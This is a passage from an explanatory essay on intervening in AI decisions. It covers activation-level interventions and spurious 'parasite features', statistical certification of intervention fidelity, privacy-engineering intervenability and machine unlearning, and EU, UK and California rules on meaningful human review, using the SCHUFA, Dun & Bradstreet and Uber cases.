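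Linear mappings can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that needs only two directions in the activations: one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Suppose one unit, g, is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and no later layer uses it. Another unit, n, makes the next verb plural if it is positive. It is −1 for all these sentences because their subjects are singular. We can define a = g and b = n − 2g, which is a reversible linear change of coordinates. "The man" has a = −1 and b = 1. Copying a = 1 from "the woman" while keeping b = 1, then converting back, gives n = b + 2a = 3, so the verb becomes plural. This wrongly suggests that the network makes verbs agree with gender.

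Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in pythia-1b, a real language model, with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. That case is harmless because few people would believe in verbs that agree with gender. The other case is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 per cent of the time, and other researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry the one. If so, copying "no carry" into the run for 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible mapping found one that worked well. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions involved, however, the model still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions for ordinary addition, but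 it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Keeping edits close to natural states might not catch a parasite feature, because the network may often use the steering direction for other inputs. The edited state can then be ordinary for the network, though not for this sentence. Deleting the supposed variable, as in the addition test, is a more direct check. Another is to look at where an account fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces the single accuracy figure with a search for groups of inputs on which a proposed algorithm is nearly perfect, because an average of 80 per cent could mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest.

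### What a finite number of interventions can support

Nobody can try every swap in a large network, so published accuracies are estimates from a sample. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats them as such. The evaluator first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how to score each trial between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score over that whole population. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, a standard bound says that

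n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials put the sample average within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 trials.

The bound fails if the evaluator watches the results and stops when they look good, as people often do. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every stage simultaneously and so remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. The evaluator may also search for failures, provided that the average gives less weight to kinds of intervention that are more common in the search than in the declared population.

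In one experiment, Asiaee tested several methods of removing half of the 512 units in the second hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The test was whether the smaller network still matched the original when both received activations from a second image. When each remaining unit's activation was swapped with a probability of 0.5, the best method produced a network that agreed with the original only 69 per cent of the time, and no method could support a claim of 90 per cent fidelity. With a swap probability of 0.1, the same method reached 99 per cent agreement, and 64 trials were enough to certify at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for a cruder type of confidence sequence. A claim that the smaller network is faithful is therefore incomplete without a statement of how severe the interventions are.

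In the language model GPT-2 Small, the certificates concerned attention heads, the components that move information between words. On the sentence-completion task, restoring 3 heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the clean behaviour, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2 per cent. About a hundred trials were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90 per cent for either set. Such a certificate covers only the estimate. Asiaee says explicitly that it doesn't establish whether the chosen explanation captures the real causal structure, and a very good certificate could be issued for a parasite feature.

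### What a system must provide

To set a concept in this sense, a person needs access to the weights and activations, which excludes anyone who can only send in an input and read the answer. They also need a mapping from activations to concepts that has passed tests on new inputs and checks such as deletion. The edits should stay near states that natural inputs produce. They often won't, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far they stray and repeating the test in different contexts. The insurer's physician can do none of this alone, and can correct the fluid estimate only because whoever built the network gave it a labelled slot.

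### Correcting a belief and setting a value

When the physician does overwrite that slot, the arithmetic is the same as when an engineer zeroes it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, give a general definition that covers both. They treat an intervention on a concept as updating a belief by Bayes' rule. The network's estimate is the prior, the user supplies evidence, and the result is the posterior:

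P(fluid | scan, examination) ∝ P(examination | fluid) × P(fluid | scan)

Suppose the physician's examination finds no fluid. The examination finds none in 90 per cent of people without fluid, but also in 20 per cent of people who have it. With the network's 0.9 as the prior, the posterior probability of fluid is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09) = 0.67. The probability of heart failure drops from 0.73 to 0.57, which does not change the refusal.

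Barbiero and colleagues then describe two special cases that do not use the network's own estimate. A ground-truth correction sets the concept to its true value, c*, as the user reports it, and a do-intervention sets it to a constant, k, that the experimenter chooses. For the refused applicant, c* and k are both 0, so either intervention lowers the probability to 0.15. The results differ for the second applicant, who does have fluid in the lung. The physician enters 1 and the probability stays at 0.73, while the engineer studying the effect of do(fluid = 0) enters 0 again and gets 0.12.

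The physician's value is a claim about a patient, so it can be wrong. The engineer sets the value to 0 to measure the effect on the output, without claiming that 0 is true of any patient, so the experiment is sound as long as the engineer measures that effect correctly.

Putting both under Bayes' rule hides the difference between observing a value and setting it in the hospital example. Learning that an applicant has no fluid is evidence about the heart, because the two conditions often occur together, so a full update of beliefs would also lower the heart estimate. Setting fluid to 0 leaves the heart estimate at 0.2, because the network has no path from fluid to heart. Overwriting the slot therefore treats the physician's finding as a do-intervention, even though the physician meant it as evidence.

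## What does intervenability mean in privacy engineering?

Privacy engineering is the practice of building data-protection requirements into technical systems. In this field, intervenability means that people can interfere with the processing of their personal data, whether or not the processing leads to a decision. The applicant in the X-ray example may want the insurer to correct the fluid estimate, delete the scan, stop sharing it with other companies, or leave it out of the next training run. None of the last three requests has to change the refusal.

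### The German protection goals

"Intervenability" translates the German *Intervenierbarkeit*. IT security specialists had long worked with three "protection goals": confidentiality, integrity and availability. In 2009 Martin Rost, of the data protection authority in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, and the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann revisited these goals, and work began on further ones for privacy. IT security mainly protects an organisation, whereas data protection protects the people whose data the organisation holds.

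Rost (2010), in *Die Neuen Schutzziele* ("The New Protection Goals"), gives an early definition of intervenability, which requires an organisation to design its procedures so that data subjects can effectively exercise their rights. He wanted goals that inspectors could check quickly, because there were few of them. He quotes an official in North Rhine-Westphalia who had two or two and a half staff to check how 700,000 companies monitored their employees, enough to inspect each company about once every thousand years. Rost and Bock (2011), in *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, proposed merging the goals with privacy by design, an international set of principles for considering privacy from the start.

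Marit Hansen, of the same authority, widened the definition. Hansen (2012), *Top 10 Mistakes in System Design from a Privacy Perspective*, describes intervenability as the possibility for the parties involved in ongoing or planned privacy-relevant data processing to interfere with it, in order to correct and counterbalance it where necessary. Unlike Rost's version, which concerns the data subject's legal rights, Hansen's covers every party, including the organisation itself, and doesn't mention rights.

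Hansen, Jensen and Rost (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, set out all six goals as properties of a system:

- Confidentiality: unauthorised parties cannot access the data or the services that process them.
- Integrity: nobody can change the data or services without authorisation or without detection.
- Availability: access to the data and services is always possible, promptly and in a form people can understand and use.
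- Unlinkability: nobody can link data across domains that have different purposes and contexts.
- Transparency: people can understand and reconstruct all the processing at any time, including its legal and organisational setting.
- Intervenability: "intervention is possible concerning all ongoing or planned privacy-relevant data processing".

The last definition is nearly circular, and it no longer specifies who intervenes. In *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, a talk from the same month, Hansen (2015) asks who intervenes, where, when and how. For "who", she names the data subject, the controller and the supervisory authority, but she answers "when" with two more questions, whether always and how quickly.

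### Conflicts between the goals

Hansen and colleagues arrange the goals in three opposed pairs: confidentiality and availability; unlinkability and transparency; and integrity and intervenability. The third pair ranges from complete integrity, where no data or process ever changes and the organisation makes the rules, to complete intervenability, where the individual can change anything.

This conflict is milder than it looks, because their definition of integrity forbids only unauthorised or undetected changes. The insurer can therefore correct the applicant's file if an authorised employee makes the change and the system logs it. The conflict is harder to avoid when a record is supposed to be complete. Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012), in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, give the example of an archive that nobody may alter, even to erase personal data. Backups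 raise a similar problem, since security staff like to keep them for a long time. Rost (2025), in *Wie viel IT-Grundschutz „steckt“ im SDM?*, a talk comparing German methods for security and data protection, recommends copying a backup without the deleted records if there is no other way. This can be expensive, but it works even with write-once media.

Intervenability can also conflict with unlinkability. An insurer that has removed all names from its training data may be unable to find the applicant's scan when the applicant asks the insurer to delete it. A help desk has to check who is asking, and Hansen warns against letting a single point of contact become a central place for collecting data.

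Some obstacles are not technical. Hansen describes homes for people who need care, with cameras and bed sensors that alert a monitoring service after a fall. The residents could not switch the sensors off because the provider would have been liable for an accident it missed. An off switch would be easy to build, but somebody would first have to agree to take over the liability.

### Who may intervene, and by what means

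Data subjects can intervene before processing starts by refusing consent, during it by withdrawing consent or objecting, and afterwards by complaining to an authority or going to court. Controllers also need ways to intervene, and Zwingelberg and Hansen list stopping a running process, manually overruling automated decisions, and erasing data from backups as well as from the main system. Controllers must also be able to direct the contractors who process data for them. Supervisory authorities intervene mostly by issuing orders.

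The most detailed list comes from the software engineers Meis and Heisel (2016), in *Understanding the Privacy Goal Intervenability*. They went through an international privacy standard, ISO/IEC 29100, and a draft of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and extracted 18 requirements for intervenability and 7 for transparency. They then sorted the interventions by who makes them and what effects they can have:

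| Who | Intervention | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Refuse consent | No processing |
| Data subject | Withdraw consent, or object | No processing, restricted processing or erasure |
| Data subject | Review the data | Access |
| Data subject | Challenge accuracy | Correction, amendment or erasure |
| Data subject | Challenge completeness | Amendment or erasure |
| Data subject | Request a copy | A copy of the data |
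| Authority | Order a ban on processing | No processing or restricted processing |
| Authority | Order rectification | Correction or amendment |
| Authority | Order erasure | Erasure |
| Authority | Suspend data flows | No transfer to a recipient abroad |

A designer also has to specify when each intervention by a data subject is possible and what its consequences are. For a "withdraw consent" button, for example, the designer has to decide whether pressing it erases the data or only stops their use.

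Meis and Heisel tie all these options to transparency, because people can't use an option they don't know about. The controller must tell data subjects which interventions exist before processing starts, and must later report on the progress of a request or explain a refusal. Authorities also need information so they can tell when to step in. None of the 33 related papers Meis and Heisel reviewed mentioned the duty to report on progress. Hansen agrees that intervention works best with enough transparency, but adds that a lack of it may be the reason to intervene. In her view, people need to know at least how they can intervene, even if they know little about the processing. For example, the refused applicant can demand a review without knowing about the fluid estimate.

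Their table has no entry for contesting an automated decision. The applicant could challenge the accuracy of the 0.9 as data, but nothing in the table obliges the insurer to reconsider the refusal. Hansen and colleagues do include manual override of automated decisions among their techniques, along with help desks and stop buttons.

### The Standard Data Protection Model

In Germany the goals have become part of an official method, *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), which translates the GDPR's requirements into technical and organisational measures. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of German data protection authorities, adopted version 3.1 in May 2024. The model uses the six goals and adds a seventh, data minimisation. Its list of legal requirements includes correcting data, erasing them, restricting their processing, and being able to intervene in automated decisions. An inspector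 compares the measures in a reference catalogue with those the organisation has taken. The controller must establish a lawful purpose and legal basis before applying the model, because it doesn't replace the legal analysis.

A slightly revised version, 3.1a, followed in 2025. Rost explains that the model treats the organisation processing the data as the main attacker, whereas IT security guards against hackers and disloyal staff. This is why a perfectly secure system can still fail on intervenability. He estimates that a few tens of thousands of German organisations use the model, and many smaller ones apply only parts of it.

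### Erasing a record from a trained network

Deleting a record from a training database does not change the weights of a network already trained on it, so whatever the record contributed to them remains.

Deleting a person's record does not remove its effect on a model already calculated from it. For example, an insurer might predict next year's cost per customer by averaging the costs of four past customers. These were 200, 300, 400 and 1,100 euros, so the prediction is 500. The fourth customer asks for erasure and the insurer deletes the 1,100, but the stored prediction is still 500. Recalculating it from the other three gives 300. The insurer could also subtract the customer's contribution directly, (4 × 500 − 1,100) / 3 = 300, if it did so before deleting the record. This subtraction doesn't work for a neural network, because each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier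 steps produced, so removing one record would change every step after its first use.

Retraining from scratch without the record is the cleanest solution, but it is expensive and requires the insurer to have kept everyone else's data.

Retraining after an erasure request takes less computation if the model is built in separate parts. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Suppose the first shard holds 200 and 300, and the second 400 and 1,100. Their averages are 250 and 750, and the combined prediction is 500. After the fourth customer's request, the insurer retrains only the second model, which now gives 400, and the prediction becomes 325. This differs from the 300 above, but the erasure is complete because the same two-shard procedure would have produced 325 if the fourth customer's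 record had never been there.

Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. With ten equal shards, one request means retraining on a tenth of the data, but ten requests from randomly placed customers will affect six or seven shards on average. Each model also learns from less data, which can make it less accurate, and the insurer has to record whose data went into which shard. Rost had similarly asked in 2010 that processes be separable by case, so that one person's intervention does not disturb the whole system.

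Approximate unlearning adjusts the network's existing weights. One common method trains the network to do worse on the records it should forget and to keep its performance on the others. The result should behave like a network that never saw those records. Whether it does has to be tested, and the evidence for language models is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve a model's general usefulness. The models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization, which rounds the weights so that they take up less memory, they kept 83 per cent. The likely reason is that these methods change the weights very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 either way.

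In another test, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about others that nobody could have guessed from the first set. This recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy. Both results suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it from the weights. They come from language models that had learned text or facts, so they don't show how much a medical classifier retains about one patient. The second test also requires retraining the model, which an outsider who can only send it questions may not be able to do.

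Even perfect unlearning of a record may not remove the information that the person who asked for it wanted removed. If five documents mention the applicant's illness and the developer removes the influence of one, the model may still have learned about the illness from the other four.

### When do the weights count as personal data?

Hansen cites the EU data protection authorities' position that withdrawing consent is not retroactive but should, in principle, prevent any further processing of the person's data. If the applicant withdraws consent after training, the training itself stays lawful. Whether the insurer may keep using the network depends partly on whether the weights still contain personal data.

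The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge this case by case. If the developer processed the training data unlawfully, an authority can order the erasure of some of the data or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model.

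The three numbers in the insurer's final formula, −2, 3 and 1.5, could hardly reveal anything about a particular patient. The layers that turn a scan into a fluid estimate have far more weights, and the insurer would need evidence that nobody can recover a patient's data from them. It would not be enough to show that the network no longer repeats a record when asked if simply rounding the weights could bring the record back. A filter that blocks certain answers is weaker still because, in Meis and Heisel's terms, it restricts processing without erasing any data.

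### Intervenability at work

Research on workplace AI also uses the term "intervenability". Herrmann's use of it builds on his 1992 work on "intervening use" and a 2017 paper with Albrecht Schmidt about controlling automated processes, not on the privacy goals. For him, a system has intervenability if its interface combines the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention requires. In his account, an intervention is always an exception with a limited duration or scope, after which the system returns to normal.

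He illustrates the point with trucks whose braking assistant reacts to cars merging from a slip road. Some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to turn it back on. An intervention button would suspend it for a set time and signal when it is active again. If drivers press the button at every slip road, somebody should reconfigure the assistant. A system that wrongly suspects people with dual citizenship of benefit fraud should also be reconfigured if staff keep correcting it.

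Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention by the mental effort they take. For decisions about individual cases, an underwriter could:

1. reject the network's answer and wait for new information;
2. change the decision in this case;
3. change the data, a threshold or a rule for this case;
4. make such a change to see what happens;
5. make it for certain types of future case;
6. intervene in several connected cases, watching for side effects.

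To support this, he asks for an interface that gives users the information to decide whether and how to intervene, and that shows everyone affected when an intervention begins and ends. Users must be able to reach the controls quickly, end an intervention quickly and undo its effects. They must also be able to choose among levels of intervention that suit the work, and to intervene separately in the system's sensing, decisions and actions. The system must document interventions so that staff can discuss them later. Managers have to back employees who reject an answer, because these measures help little if employees fear the consequences. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) applies the idea to whole workflows in which AI is one of several components.

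Herrmann derived the levels by analysis, not from observing users, and he knows of no one who has built a complete intervention interface. Laboratory tests are difficult because the situations that call for intervention are rare and hard to predict. The requirements are plausible, but nobody knows whether an interface that met them all would lead to better decisions.

Herrmann's sense and the privacy engineers' sense both cover an underwriter overriding a refusal. Only the privacy engineers' sense covers erasure, because an applicant who asks for a scan to be erased does not want it to come back when the intervention ends. Herrmann also gives the power to intervene to a user who works with the system, whereas the privacy engineers give it to the data subject, who may never see the system.

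### What a system must support

In privacy engineering, intervenability requires the insurer first to be able to find an applicant's data wherever they are stored, including backups, contractors' systems and training sets. It must then be able to correct, restrict or erase them, and to stop processing one person's data without shutting down the service for everyone. It needs a contact point that checks identities and reports on progress, staff with the authority to act, and a procedure for carrying out a regulator's orders. If it trains networks on the data, it also needs a way to remove a person's influence from the weights, or good evidence that the weights reveal nobody's data.

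Hansen observes that intervenability often can't be achieved within the IT system alone, is hard to formalise and measure, and requires a running system with clear responsibilities, so a prototype is not enough.

The definition covers data from collection to deletion, and applies even if the insurer never makes a decision about the person. The legal right to human intervention is narrower because it concerns particular automated decisions. An insurer could erase every record on request and still let the network decide every refusal alone. It could also have a physician review every refusal but have no way to delete scans.

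## When does data-protection law count a human as having intervened?

Under the EU's GDPR, a human can be involved before or after an automated decision. If someone takes a real part before the decision, the rule on solely automated decisions does not apply. If nobody does, the person affected can in most cases demand that a human review the decision afterwards. The insurer's physician could do much the same work at either stage, but the refused applicant's rights would differ.

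### Article 22

Both roles come from Article 22 of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The ICO, the UK regulator, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect in its guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. A refusal of health cover is hard to distinguish from a refusal of credit.

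The article allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, the authorising law sets the safeguards, and Article 22 doesn't specify a minimum.

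A stricter rule covers health data and other sensitive categories, such as religion and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use them only if the person has explicitly consented to that use, or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must have suitable safeguards in either case. A chest X-ray is health data, so the insurer can't justify an automated refusal just by arguing that it needs the decision to offer a contract. Unless such a law applies, it also needs the applicant's explicit consent to the use of the scan. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is to go without cover. Consent would more likely count as freely given if the insurer offered a physician's assessment to anyone who declined the automated one.

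### Before the decision and after it

If the network gives the applicant a 0.73 and the insurer sends a refusal letter without anyone looking at it, the decision is solely automated. If the insurer relies on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision, can point out that an examination found no fluid, and can contest the result.

Suppose a physician reads every scan that scores above 0.5, considers the medical records and then decides. Article 22 no longer applies, so the applicant can't use it to demand a review by a second human, even if the physician misread the scan. The applicant keeps other rights, such as access to the data and correction of errors, but none obliges the insurer to reconsider a human decision that the applicant thinks is wrong.

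The insurer therefore has fewer duties to the applicant after the decision if it can show that a person took part before it. This gives the insurer a reason to exaggerate that person's part, and regulators have concentrated on preventing this. Offering a review afterwards doesn't reduce the insurer's duties, because the original refusal was still automatic and stands for everyone who doesn't ask for a review.

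### Authority, competence and time

The main European test comes from guidelines that the European Data Protection Board's predecessor adopted in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without actually influencing them, the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

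The guidelines set much the same standard for a review after the decision, but the reviewer must also consider anything the affected person has added. A physician who reopened the file, saw 0.73 again and confirmed the refusal without reading the applicant's letter would not meet this standard.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), turns the test into a list of criteria. The first is competence in the legal sense, meaning that altering the outcome is part of the person's job. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole application that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's presence doesn't count as human intervention.

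The second criterion is training in both the subject and the system's capabilities and limits. Disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. The insurer probably needs someone who can read a chest X-ray, so an underwriter who knows only the pricing rules would not qualify.

The third is independence and diligence. An employer that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many results they may dispute, or penalise them for doing so. Reviewers may also defer to the machine of their own accord, and the AEPD recommends continuous checks on the process, in some cases with more than one reviewer. (How well real reviewers perform is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

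The last criterion covers the means to do the job: a procedure that lets the person step in before the decision takes effect, the necessary information, suitable software and enough time. Some decisions, such as whether a passenger may board a flight, take effect too quickly for any review. The AEPD calculates that someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day must read about 21 pages a minute. At the insurer, a physician who needs ten minutes for each case can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If the network proposes 480 refusals a day, the insurer needs ten physicians, because a single physician would have only one minute for each applicant.

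None of this sets a rate of disagreement that proves a review is real. If physicians overturn 1 per cent of the network's refusals, they may be rubber-stamping the rest, or the other 99 per cent may be correct. An inspector would have to look at what the physicians read, how long they spent on it and what happened to those who disagreed with the network.

### When somebody else's score decides

If another company runs the network and the insurer only receives the 0.73, each could say that the decision was not its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this kind of arrangement in case C-634/21, *SCHUFA*, on 7 December 2023.

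SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

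According to the AEPD's summary, the Court held that automatically generating a value from personal data is a decision under Article 22 if the company passes the value to a third party that relies on it decisively in making its own decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

A gap in protection was central to the Court's reasoning. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask for an explanation from the lender, which didn't have one, while the company that did would not have to give it. Although the text describes Article 22 as a right, the Court also read it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply whether or not anybody complains.

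For the insurer, the ruling means that having an employee make the final decision may not be enough to count as human intervention. If its underwriters almost always refuse anyone whose outside score is above 0.5, the scoring company has already made an automated decision and has to justify it under one of the exceptions. If they regularly weigh the score against medical records and reach their own view, the score is one piece of evidence among others. The judgment sets no threshold for how often the result has to follow the score, since "in almost all cases" only describes OQ's situation.

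### What the applicant can ask to have explained

An applicant who doesn't know why the network refused cover will find it hard to contest the refusal. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

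A mobile-phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK's finances as inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but a federal court found that it had breached its duty to CK. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, declined to do so because it thought the company had already provided enough information. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

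The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

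This is easy to do for the refused applicant. With the heart estimate at 0.2, the probability falls to 0.5 when −2 + 3 × fluid + 0.3 = 0, which gives a fluid estimate of about 0.57. The insurer could write: "The system estimated fluid in your lung at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would have offered you cover if the estimate had been below 0.57." An applicant who has no fluid in the lung would then know what to dispute, whereas the formula alone would help few people.

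The Court rejected a blanket exemption for trade secrets. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

The Court linked the right to an explanation with the rights to express a view and to contest the decision. An explanation that described credit scoring in general, but gave CK nothing to check against their own finances, would not help CK exercise those rights.

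### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch courts have had to judge whether particular employees took a meaningful part in a decision. In one case, Uber's systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that the decision was solely automated. Uber replied that a specialist team investigated such flags and that at least two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the process.

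The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 in the case of three of the drivers. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, this was because nobody had heard the drivers and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

The ruling put the burden of proof on the company. A second person's agreement adds little if both people see only the fraud flag. It also mattered that nobody had asked the drivers for their side, although Article 22 mentions a person's point of view only among the safeguards that follow a decision. A reviewer who never hears from the driver is unlikely to have any evidence that the system lacked.

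In related proceedings, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information on how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company based in India, brought a similar claim. In 2021 the district court found that Ola's system, without any person being involved, deducted money from drivers' earnings for supposedly invalid rides. In 2023 the appeal court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

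### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite part of Article 22. As of December 2026, the package is still a proposal, and the 2016 text remains in force.

The proposed change mostly concerns the contract exception. At present, an organisation has to show that it needs an automated decision, which is harder if a human alternative would be equally effective. The Commission wants the exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". It would also replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when they are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this moves away from a general ban. The Commission's stated aim is legal certainty.

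*The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. A later compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the form of a right but still dealt with the contract exception. According to its explanatory text, the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it, but if several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

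The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). It had not done so by 25 October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposal to the Uber case in a study reported by netzpolitik.org. They concluded that Uber could more easily have defended automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a human could have made the decisions. That seems right, but the proposal keeps the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so the drivers could still have demanded a review after Uber had closed their accounts. They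 would have lost an argument that Uber should not have closed the accounts automatically in the first place. For someone whose income depends on the account, a review some weeks later is worth less than preventing the automated closure.

The proposal would change less for the insurer, because the restriction on health data would stay. The insurer would still need explicit consent or a suitable law before its network could refuse people based on their X-rays.

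### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserts four new articles, 22A to 22D, into the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. They were not fully in force in late January 2026, but the ICO has since confirmed in a notice on its website that all the Act's data-protection provisions apply. The guidance below the notice still describes the old Article 22, including the three exceptions, which no longer limit most automated decisions in the UK.

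Under the new articles, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if it informs people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also cover decisions authorised by law, for which the EU text has no minimum list of safeguards. But an automated decision based even partly on health data requires either explicit consent to all the processing behind it, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. The British insurer is therefore in much the same position as its European counterpart, while a British lender that uses only financial data has more freedom.

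The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful. This could settle difficult cases quickly, but it could also let a government declare a fairly superficial review sufficient.

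California defines the human's part in more detail. Its privacy agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

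| Rule | When a decision counts as automated | What the human must have or do |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines of 2018 | Nobody is involved, or the involvement is only a token gesture | Have the authority and competence to change the decision; consider all the relevant data |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | There is no meaningful human involvement in taking it | Not defined; the extent of profiling is one factor, and a minister can add rules |
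| California's regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Know how to interpret and use the output; analyse it and other relevant information; have the authority to change the decision |

A clerk who can only click "confirm" would not count as having intervened under any of the three texts. The outcome is more likely to differ for a qualified underwriter who may overturn a refusal but looks only at the score. That underwriter has not intervened under California's regulations, which require a review of other relevant information, and probably has not under the EU guidelines, for the same reason. In the UK, the answer depends on how courts and regulators interpret "meaningful". None of the three texts states how much time a reviewer needs, so the AEPD's criteria are most useful on that point.

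California also has a version of the second role. People can generally opt out of automated technology for significant decisions, but a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The regulations cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The final text drops insurance, which an earlier draft included, so the X-ray applicant would probably have no such right under these rules.

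### The AI Act's duty on designers

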